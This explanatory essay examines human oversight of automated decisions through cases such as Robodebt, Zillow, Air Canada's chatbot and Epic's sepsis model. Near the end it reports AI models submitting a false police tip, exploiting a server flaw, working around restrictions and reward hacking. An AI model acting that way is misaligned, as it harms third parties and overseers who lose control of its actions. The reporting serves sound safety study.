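The likely explanation is that other people can see some of a judge's mistakes but not others. The mistake is obvious when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. If the judge was following a recommendation to release, some of the blame for the obvious mistake falls on whoever wrote the recommendation. Albright shows that the results fit this account, but we can't tell from court records what the judges were thinking. Some may have felt they ought to do what the legislature wanted.

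The same incentive can discourage a reviewer from overriding a model. If the bank's model recommends refusal and the officer approves the loan anyway, a default will look like the officer's fault. If the officer refuses, nobody will learn whether the applicant would have repaid. Even an officer with full authority to override the model is safer agreeing with it, so the bank can't assume that its officers will override it when they know better. Agreeing more often doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, most judges made worse decisions than the algorithm they overrode.

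### Skills that fade with disuse

A reviewer also has to stay good at the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in chemical plants and other factories where a computer ran the process and a person watched it. The person had to take over when something went wrong, which is when the job is hardest. But someone who only watches gets no practice, and both manual skills and knowledge of the process fade without use. The first people to supervise automated plants had usually run them by hand, but Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those skills.

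According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. So as a system improves and its errors become rarer, a reviewer may catch a smaller share of them, and the 60% in the example above could fall.

Bainbridge also pointed out that a company often installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. She called this an impossible task, because the operator can't repeat the calculations quickly enough and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Her suggestions included letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time on every shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to step in.

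*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a much-discussed study of skill loss. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study covered four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced a narrow AI system for spotting adenomas. The system was on for some days and off for others, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

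The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. A hospital that compared only days with and without the AI would conclude that it helped, although the doctors had found adenomas more often before the AI was introduced. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap between the earlier rate and the AI-assisted rate could have been due to chance.

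The study did not assign doctors or periods at random, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Rates fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period.

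A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

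| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. Their later figure of 36.3% partly reflects a different mix of patients, and several of them did few examinations in the last phase.

Both studies may be right. Doctors in Poland were still using the AI on other days, while those in Norway no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland might disappear some time after the AI is removed. If so, the Polish doctors may have been paying less attention because they were used to having help, without having lost the skill. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a modest decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found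 direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. Bainbridge's concern about people who never learn to do the work by hand would take years to test.

### Making people answer first

One way to keep reviewers thinking is cognitive forcing, which makes it harder to accept advice automatically. In the best-known version, people have to give their own answer before they see the system's.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this version in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with one that made people wait for the AI's advice and one that made them ask for it. Their 199 participants chose which ingredients to replace to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing people the AI's advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for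 people who enjoy effortful thinking. An organisation that chooses software by asking staff what they like could therefore reject the most useful design.

Giving an answer first can also make people reluctant to change it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 expert quiz players who competed in teams with AI systems. On some questions, the people on each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. The teams did better than either the people or the AI systems alone. In 5.5% of cases, they reached the right answer when neither the people nor the AI had started with it.

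Teams missed correct suggestions more often (3.9%) than they were misled by wrong ones (1.7%). When one AI teammate repeated the team's own wrong answer, teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. When people and AI disagreed, choosing by the AI systems' stated confidence was hardly better than guessing. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

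Every team answered before seeing the AI's suggestions, so the tournament can't show whether teams would have done worse if they had seen them immediately. The question writers also aimed for questions on which people and AI had different strengths, and the systems used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Results from other studies are mixed. Raees and Papangelis classified the effects of measures meant to improve reliance, including cognitive forcing. Seven studies found that reliance improved, five found that it got worse and six found no clear effect. Almost all the studies they reviewed used novices, who may behave differently from professional reviewers.

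Answering first also takes longer, since the reviewer does the whole job before seeing the system's answer. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. The method therefore suits a small number of important or doubtful cases better than all 10,000.

### Human oversight in EU law

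Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that assess whether people are creditworthy. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system.

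These rules do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although separate provisions apply to public authorities.

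Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk systems will also have to make sure that the people overseeing them are competent. Together, these rules cover several of the conditions for useful review, particularly competence and authority. But Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or a limit on how many they may introduce. A bank could therefore give its officers training and an override button and still have the 238 errors in the example.

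Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, criticized such rules more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. If something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the person who was supposed to be checking.

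The experiments support Green's first point for many decision tasks, although the bird pictures and the quiz teams are exceptions. Human oversight also has purposes besides accuracy. A person can listen to an applicant's objection, explain a refusal or shut down a system that has obviously failed, and average error rates reflect little of this.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, with public review before they adopt the system. To meet that standard, an agency would have to report the 198 errors its reviewers introduced as well as the 60 they corrected. Green does not propose removing people from these decisions.

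## What happens to organisations that rely on a system beyond its competence?

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process later known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments that it believed people should not have received. According to Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The process followed a hand-written rule, and its main step was simple division. Staff investigated fewer cases themselves than before, so they had fewer chances to notice when the calculation made no sense for the person concerned.

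Companies have since made similar mistakes with trained models and general-purpose ones, which cost them anywhere from a few hundred dollars to hundreds of millions. In several cases, someone in the organisation already had the information that should have prevented the mistake.

### Dividing a year's income by 26

Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns in each fortnight. People on benefits reported their earnings to the welfare agency, while the tax office held a separate figure for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the scheme, describes how Robodebt combined the two:

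1. It took the person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. It divided that income evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight, and treated any excess as income the person might have hidden.
4. It invited the person to provide evidence that they had reported correctly.
5. If they failed to do so, it demanded repayment of the benefits that the supposed extra income would have ruled out.

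Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses their job and claims benefits for the second half. They truthfully report that they are earning nothing.

| | First 13 fortnights (working) | Last 13 fortnights (on benefits) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent unreported income per fortnight | not relevant | A$1,000 |

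The false debt for each fortnight on benefits is the benefit due on the person's actual income minus the benefit due on their averaged income. In a simplified benefit system, the full payment might be A$500 a fortnight, falling by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The person was entitled to A$500, but an averaged income of A$1,000 would have entitled them to only A$50. The false debt is therefore A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the half-year.

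Averaging gets the total for the year right, but it moves half of the income from months of work into months of unemployment. This is harmless only if the person earned about the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed official data for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, and reported his findings in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income throughout the year, compared with about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5–10% of those on parenting payments. Most of the others had incomes that varied widely, often by more than A$200 a fortnight.

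The problem was clear even without the data. People usually claim unemployment benefit because they have stopped earning, so their income is bound to be uneven. Deanna Amato, who brought a test case in 2019, had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study. She told the Royal Commission it was obvious that the department had averaged her pay over the whole year. The judge in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) concluded that the flaw should have been obvious to senior public servants and ministers too.

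The fourth step was supposed to catch such mistakes, but it left the checking to the person accused. The scheme covered payments as far back as 2010–11, so someone might have had to find evidence about a job they had left five years earlier. If they didn't find it, the process treated the averaged figure as correct, whether they had hidden income or just lost their payslips.

### Warnings that changed nothing

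The loan officer in our earlier example had only a letter that the model had not seen, whereas the officials responsible for Robodebt had legal advice about the scheme's method. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging income might not comply. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, went ahead without a change in the law.

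A Cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015 as part of one of 51 social services proposals for that year's budget. According to the Royal Commission, as quoted by Beach, the proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

People who disputed their debts could appeal to a tribunal. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister cites 424 cases in which the tribunal found that the use of averaging was wrong. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that a further 114 decisions accepted averaging, but without considering the relevant law. The department did not appeal the important rulings against it and carried on as before. The Royal Commission found that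 the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in those rulings.

The tribunal rejected averaging in 424 of the 538 appeals that tested it, or 79%. Comparing those 424 decisions with the 433,000 people affected gives a failure rate of about 0.1%, which looks like noise, but that comparison is less useful because most people never appeal.

An official who ran the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read a key 2017 ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) quotes her explanation that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. Even if nobody had time to read them all, the branch could have counted how often the tribunal gave the same reason for cancelling a debt.

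The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government bodies, investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another official had intentionally misled staff at the Department of Social Services who were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. It judged both acts to be serious corrupt conduct and found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

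Misplaced trust in a machine only partly explains Robodebt. In 2021 the Federal Court judge saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that had not been public. In her preface, quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), Commissioner Catherine Holmes described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Better tests of the calculation would not have helped much, because some of the people in charge were concealing what they already knew about it.

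### The cost of Robodebt

The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people and had to promise to repay it. It paid another A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. After the Royal Commission's documents came to light, it agreed to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which Beach approved in June 2026. Payments for claims that need individual assessment are expected to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

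Money is a poor measure of the harm. Beach refers to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected with a Robodebt demand, and the new settlement covers some of their relatives. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and Prime Minister Albanese repeated the passage in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* when he received its findings.

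An automated rule repeats its mistake for everyone it applies to, whereas a caseworker who misunderstood the rules might have harmed a few dozen people before a colleague noticed. The repetition made the eventual correction simpler, because once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could cancel every debt that relied on it. But it could have accepted this years earlier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* reminds government agencies that the Federal Court judge thought the government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court for a final answer.

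The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of them about how warnings are passed on. It said managers should respond to feedback from front-line staff, and officials should pass significant tribunal rulings to the heads of their departments. It also recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, and publish the rules so that outside experts can examine them. An expert could have found the mistake in the Robodebt rule in minutes.

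### Zillow's offers on houses

Zillow, an American property website, used a narrow system to bid for houses. From 2018 its Zillow Offers business bought homes directly from owners, did some repairs and tried to resell them within a few months. Models trained on past sales estimated what each home would be worth. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it was closing the business and cutting about a quarter of its staff. It had just reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million because it had bought many for more than it now expected to sell them for. The division lost $881 million that year.

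Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. American prices had risen unusually fast during the pandemic, and then the rise slowed. A model trained on months of rapid growth had little basis for predicting when it would end. An experienced estate agent could not have predicted when either, but would have known that such growth was unlikely to last and that a company holding thousands of houses would lose a lot of money when it stopped.

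Press reports at the time gave managers a larger share of the blame. Earlier in 2021, prices had risen faster than the models predicted, so Zillow's offers were too low and it was missing its targets for buying homes. Managers responded by raising offers and buying much faster, an effort known inside the company as Project Ketchup. In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032. The models' errors would have cost much less if the company had bought fewer houses until it knew how well the earlier ones sold.

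Even a model that is right on average can lose money this way, because owners decide which offers to accept. Suppose the model values half of all houses 5% too high and the other half 5% too low. Owners, who know their homes well, accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones. The average error on the houses the company actually buys is

(0.6 × 5% − 0.2 × 5%) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 2.5%.

That is an overpayment of $10,000 on a $400,000 house. A test on a random sample of houses would show an average error of zero, because the sample would also include homes whose owners had turned down a low offer.

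Zillow's main competitor, Opendoor, also priced houses with models but avoided a comparable loss in 2021, which suggests that Zillow's own policies contributed to its loss. However, Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when interest rates rose and the housing market weakened. Careful management could reduce the risk of buying houses on a model's forecast, but the whole industry was exposed to market conditions absent from its recent data.

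### A chatbot's promise and an invented quotation

Air Canada's loss was tiny by comparison, but the case is well known because the airline tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

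In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that customers have no reason to check one part of it against another. The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because Air Canada could inspect and correct the chatbot and Moffatt could not.

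The airline didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so we don't know whether it followed hand-written rules or used a trained model. Either way, a new employee who was unsure of the policy would probably have looked it up. Apparently nobody at the airline had made sure the chatbot's answers matched the page they linked to.

Deloitte Australia had a similar problem with a report it wrote for the country's employment department. The report, published in July 2025, reviewed a computer system that penalises jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. Deloitte had used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, for part of the work. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a nonexistent book, supposedly by a colleague, on a subject outside her field. The report also contained other false references and a false quotation from the judgment in Deanna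 Amato's Robodebt case.

Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed its use of the model and repaid the final instalment of its fee of about A$440,000. The department said the recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but the references made them look better supported than they were. Rudge caught the mistake because he knew the field. Deloitte's staff and the department could have caught it in less than a minute by searching for the book's title.

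Invented references are easy to miss because they look like real ones. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that the most serious failures of AI systems in use often look plausible, and that organisations come to treat them as normal before anyone recognises the danger. This describes Deloitte's case better than Robodebt, where thousands of people complained and the tribunal repeatedly explained what was wrong.

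*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes how responsibility can also become unclear when many people handle a document in turn.

In Hill's example, an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the result. Each does competent work, but a warning in the original assessment can still be lost. If each of the three steps before approval has an 80% chance of preserving the warning, the executive will see it only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The executive is formally responsible but may not know what the decision depends on. Hill's paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens.

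### A false tip to the police

General-purpose models can now fill in forms and run commands, so a mistake can affect other people before anyone has read the output. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One of the pages was about an unsolved murder. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the model submitted a false tip through a form on the Philadelphia police site.

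The tip claimed that the sender had seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page did not describe a suspect. In Anthropic's reading of the transcript, the model seemed to be writing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone. Most adults making up sample entries for a form would realise that they should not submit them to a real murder inquiry.

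Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. This is a modern version of McCarthy's qualification problem, because nobody can list everything a model should avoid. A clearer instruction might not have been enough. In a separate test, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it predicted another confirmation page.

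The police site marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Officials have not explained why, so we can't tell whether the filter detected something false in the tip or the department was lucky. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police nine days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, which suggests the company was not monitoring its models closely enough on live websites.

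Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October along with others, some involving government websites. In another, a more capable model ran into an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a security flaw and used it to run commands on the university's server. Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. An employee who did this would usually know they were exceeding their authority. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the company's view that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", and no one has published an estimate of their cost.

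An earlier set of incidents shows how a check can be missed when two organisations share responsibility. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes security tests in which Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company's testing partner, the tests were connected to the internet, and the models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. A person in the same position might also have believed the instructions at first, but either company could have checked the connection before the tests began.

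Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company's new blocking tools stopped all the known cases in testing. This check is necessary but weak, because the company already knew about those cases when it ran the test. Anthropic is also removing or fixing training exercises that rewarded models for getting around restrictions. As a further protection, Kasneci and Kasneci recommend letting a model propose actions but requiring separate software or a person to authorise any that carry a serious risk. If form submissions had required such authorisation, the gap in the instructions would have mattered much less.

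### One model in many firms

Organisations often buy the same system or build on the same general-purpose model, so they can all make the same mistake. Suppose five banks each refuse 10% of applicants who would have repaid. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given creditworthy applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model and data, the chance is one in ten.

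Each bank still has an error rate of 10%, so none of them would see the difference in its own figures. But an applicant on parental leave would notice it, because every bank using the shared model would make the same mistake. With independent lenders, an applicant misjudged by one bank could try another, whose decision might also reveal that the first was wrong.

Buying from different suppliers helps only if their systems make different mistakes. Hill points out that several systems may reuse the same data or start from the same description of a problem, so an executive who consults all of them may learn little more than from one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar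 errors, even when different companies had built them.

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis warning model from the records company Epic before outside researchers had tested it properly. Sharing a system also has advantages, because more people have a chance to notice a fault and the supplier can correct it for every customer at once. But this works only if customers report problems and the supplier treats the reports as evidence about the system. The Australian government failed to treat its tribunal rulings this way.

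### Successes that nobody reports

These cases can't show how often reliance on automated systems goes wrong, because journalists and courts rarely have a reason to describe a system that works. Suppose 1,000 organisations adopt similar systems and 10 of the systems fail badly. If the press covers all 10 failures and 5 of the 990 successes, two thirds of the stories will be about failures, although the failure rate is 1%.

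Many failures also go unreported. Moffatt took an airline to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, but other passengers given the same wrong answer may have paid the full fare. The published cases therefore help explain how failures happen, but are a poor basis for estimating how often.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found in *Generative AI at Work* that an AI assistant raised the number of problems customer-support workers at one company solved per hour by 15% on average. The company gave the assistant to its workers in stages, so the researchers could compare those who already had it with those who were still waiting. They studied 5,172 workers in total. The assistant, a general-purpose model adapted to the company's own support conversations, suggested replies that workers could use, change or ignore.

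The average gain was 15%. Less experienced workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant's advice was of doubtful value to these experienced workers, even though the company used it for a kind of conversation that was common in its training data and a worker read each suggestion before the customer did.

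## How can an organisation find out how far to trust a system?

Before an organisation relies on a system, it needs to know how often the system is right on its own cases, which the supplier's figures may not show. Epic's sepsis warning model, which hundreds of American hospitals bought, is a useful example because outside researchers have tested two versions of it on large numbers of patients. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, is hard to recognise early, when treatment helps most.

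### The first version of Epic's model

Epic's model is a narrow system that calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and other records. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert (MedCity News, *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find*, 2021).

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76–0.83 for the first version of its sepsis prediction model. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and guessing would give 0.5. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Doctors had already given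 antibiotics in time to all but 183 of the 843 patients it caught.

Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how each side defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from hospital bills and dated the start of the illness to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan researchers used a more clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

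Epic disputed the study. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's reply that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. Epic also said the researchers' low alert threshold suited a rapid response team, which wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. The company added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

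A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more than 67% of the sepsis cases. The AUC would have stayed the same because it takes every possible threshold into account. Finding the 183 patients is a real benefit, but to do so staff would have had to deal with alerts on 6,971 hospitalisations, or about 38 for each patient found.

### Why only one alarm in eight was true

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, at Michigan's threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis (its specificity). About 7% of patients had sepsis. In a group of 1,000 patients, these rates give the following results.

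| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alarm | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 23/181, or about 13%, so roughly one alarm in eight is true. The study's own figure was 12%, and the small difference comes from rounding. If *π* is the share of patients with the condition, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then

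positive predictive value = *πs* / [*πs* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *c*)].

A lower base rate (the share of people who have the condition) makes a larger share of the alarms false, as with the bank's alarms in a wealthier district. If only 2% of patients had sepsis, about one alarm in 26 would be true. Better detection alone would still leave most alarms false. Even if the model caught all 70 patients with sepsis in the table, the 158 false alarms would keep its positive predictive value at 31%.

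The study also found that 95% of patients without an alarm did not have sepsis, only slightly more than the 93% of all patients who did not have it. In the table, the risk of sepsis is 7% for all patients and just under 6% for those without an alarm.

### The second version in four health systems

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a more flexible method, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each retrained it. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each.

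| | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7–14% of its alarms were true. But at least 74% of the new version's alarms were still false, and a threshold that worked well in one place could work badly elsewhere. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

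The model worked less well in specialist hospitals, where patients had more complex conditions and more often developed sepsis after admission. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the first version also did worse where there were more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A hospital with many such patients can't assume the model will work as well there as it does on average.

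### Two correct figures for the same model

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The model's AUC was 0.86 when they counted each hospitalisation once and 0.62 when they counted each prediction separately.

The 0.86 measures how well the model separates patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. It is based on each patient's highest score, either in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, over the whole stay.

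To calculate the 0.62, they looked at each hour of a stay, took the highest score from the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. This test is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alarm goes off.

Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold on Monday and again on Thursday, a few hours before sepsis begins. The first method counts one success and ignores Monday's alarm, while the second counts Monday's alarm as false. Patients without sepsis also stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. At an alert threshold of 25, the first method gives 6 false alarms for every true one and the second gives 24.

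Both figures are correct, but a hospital should not use the first to decide whether nurses can respond to every alarm. Tuttle and colleagues also argue that the first figure makes the model look better than it is, because choosing which score to count requires knowing when sepsis began. The second figure also depends on choices, such as the eight-hour window. In the four health systems that had retrained the model, its AUC per prediction was 0.75–0.85 with a 12-hour window, whereas the Boston hospitals used the version that Epic supplies to everyone.

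Hospitals often silence alarms for several hours after one goes off, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden on staff. In Boston, silencing them for eight hours lowered the AUC per prediction to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Early false alarms probably suppressed later alarms, when sepsis was close. A hospital that plans to silence alarms should test the model with silencing turned on.

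### Testing on local cases

An organisation has to decide what counts as a correct answer before testing a system. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

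Organisations also need to check results separately for each type of case, because a good average can come mostly from easy ones. With the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUC was only 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. About two thirds of visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and hardly any of them had sepsis. The overall figure therefore includes many easy comparisons between these patients and very ill ones.

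A bank testing its scoring model could group past applications by whether the applicant had a steady salary, was self-employed, had recently lost a job or was on parental leave, and report the error rate for each group. It should also test the model on a random sample of applications, because staff who choose the test cases will tend to pick kinds they have already thought of.

An organisation testing a general-purpose model needs to ask each question several times and in several wordings, because the answer can change between them. Repeats measure consistency, but they don't replace a wide range of questions. If the bank asks 100 questions three times each, a model that always fails on one rare type of question may still get all 300 answers right, because none of the 100 questions is of that type.

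Real requests make better test material than invented ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. They argue that ordinary safety tests are often too narrow and contain unusually difficult prompts. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

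They predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared the predictions with its behaviour after release. Across three releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model, although it did better on most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning credit in training without doing the task as intended). The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the predicted 1.7. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulated tools and the real ones.

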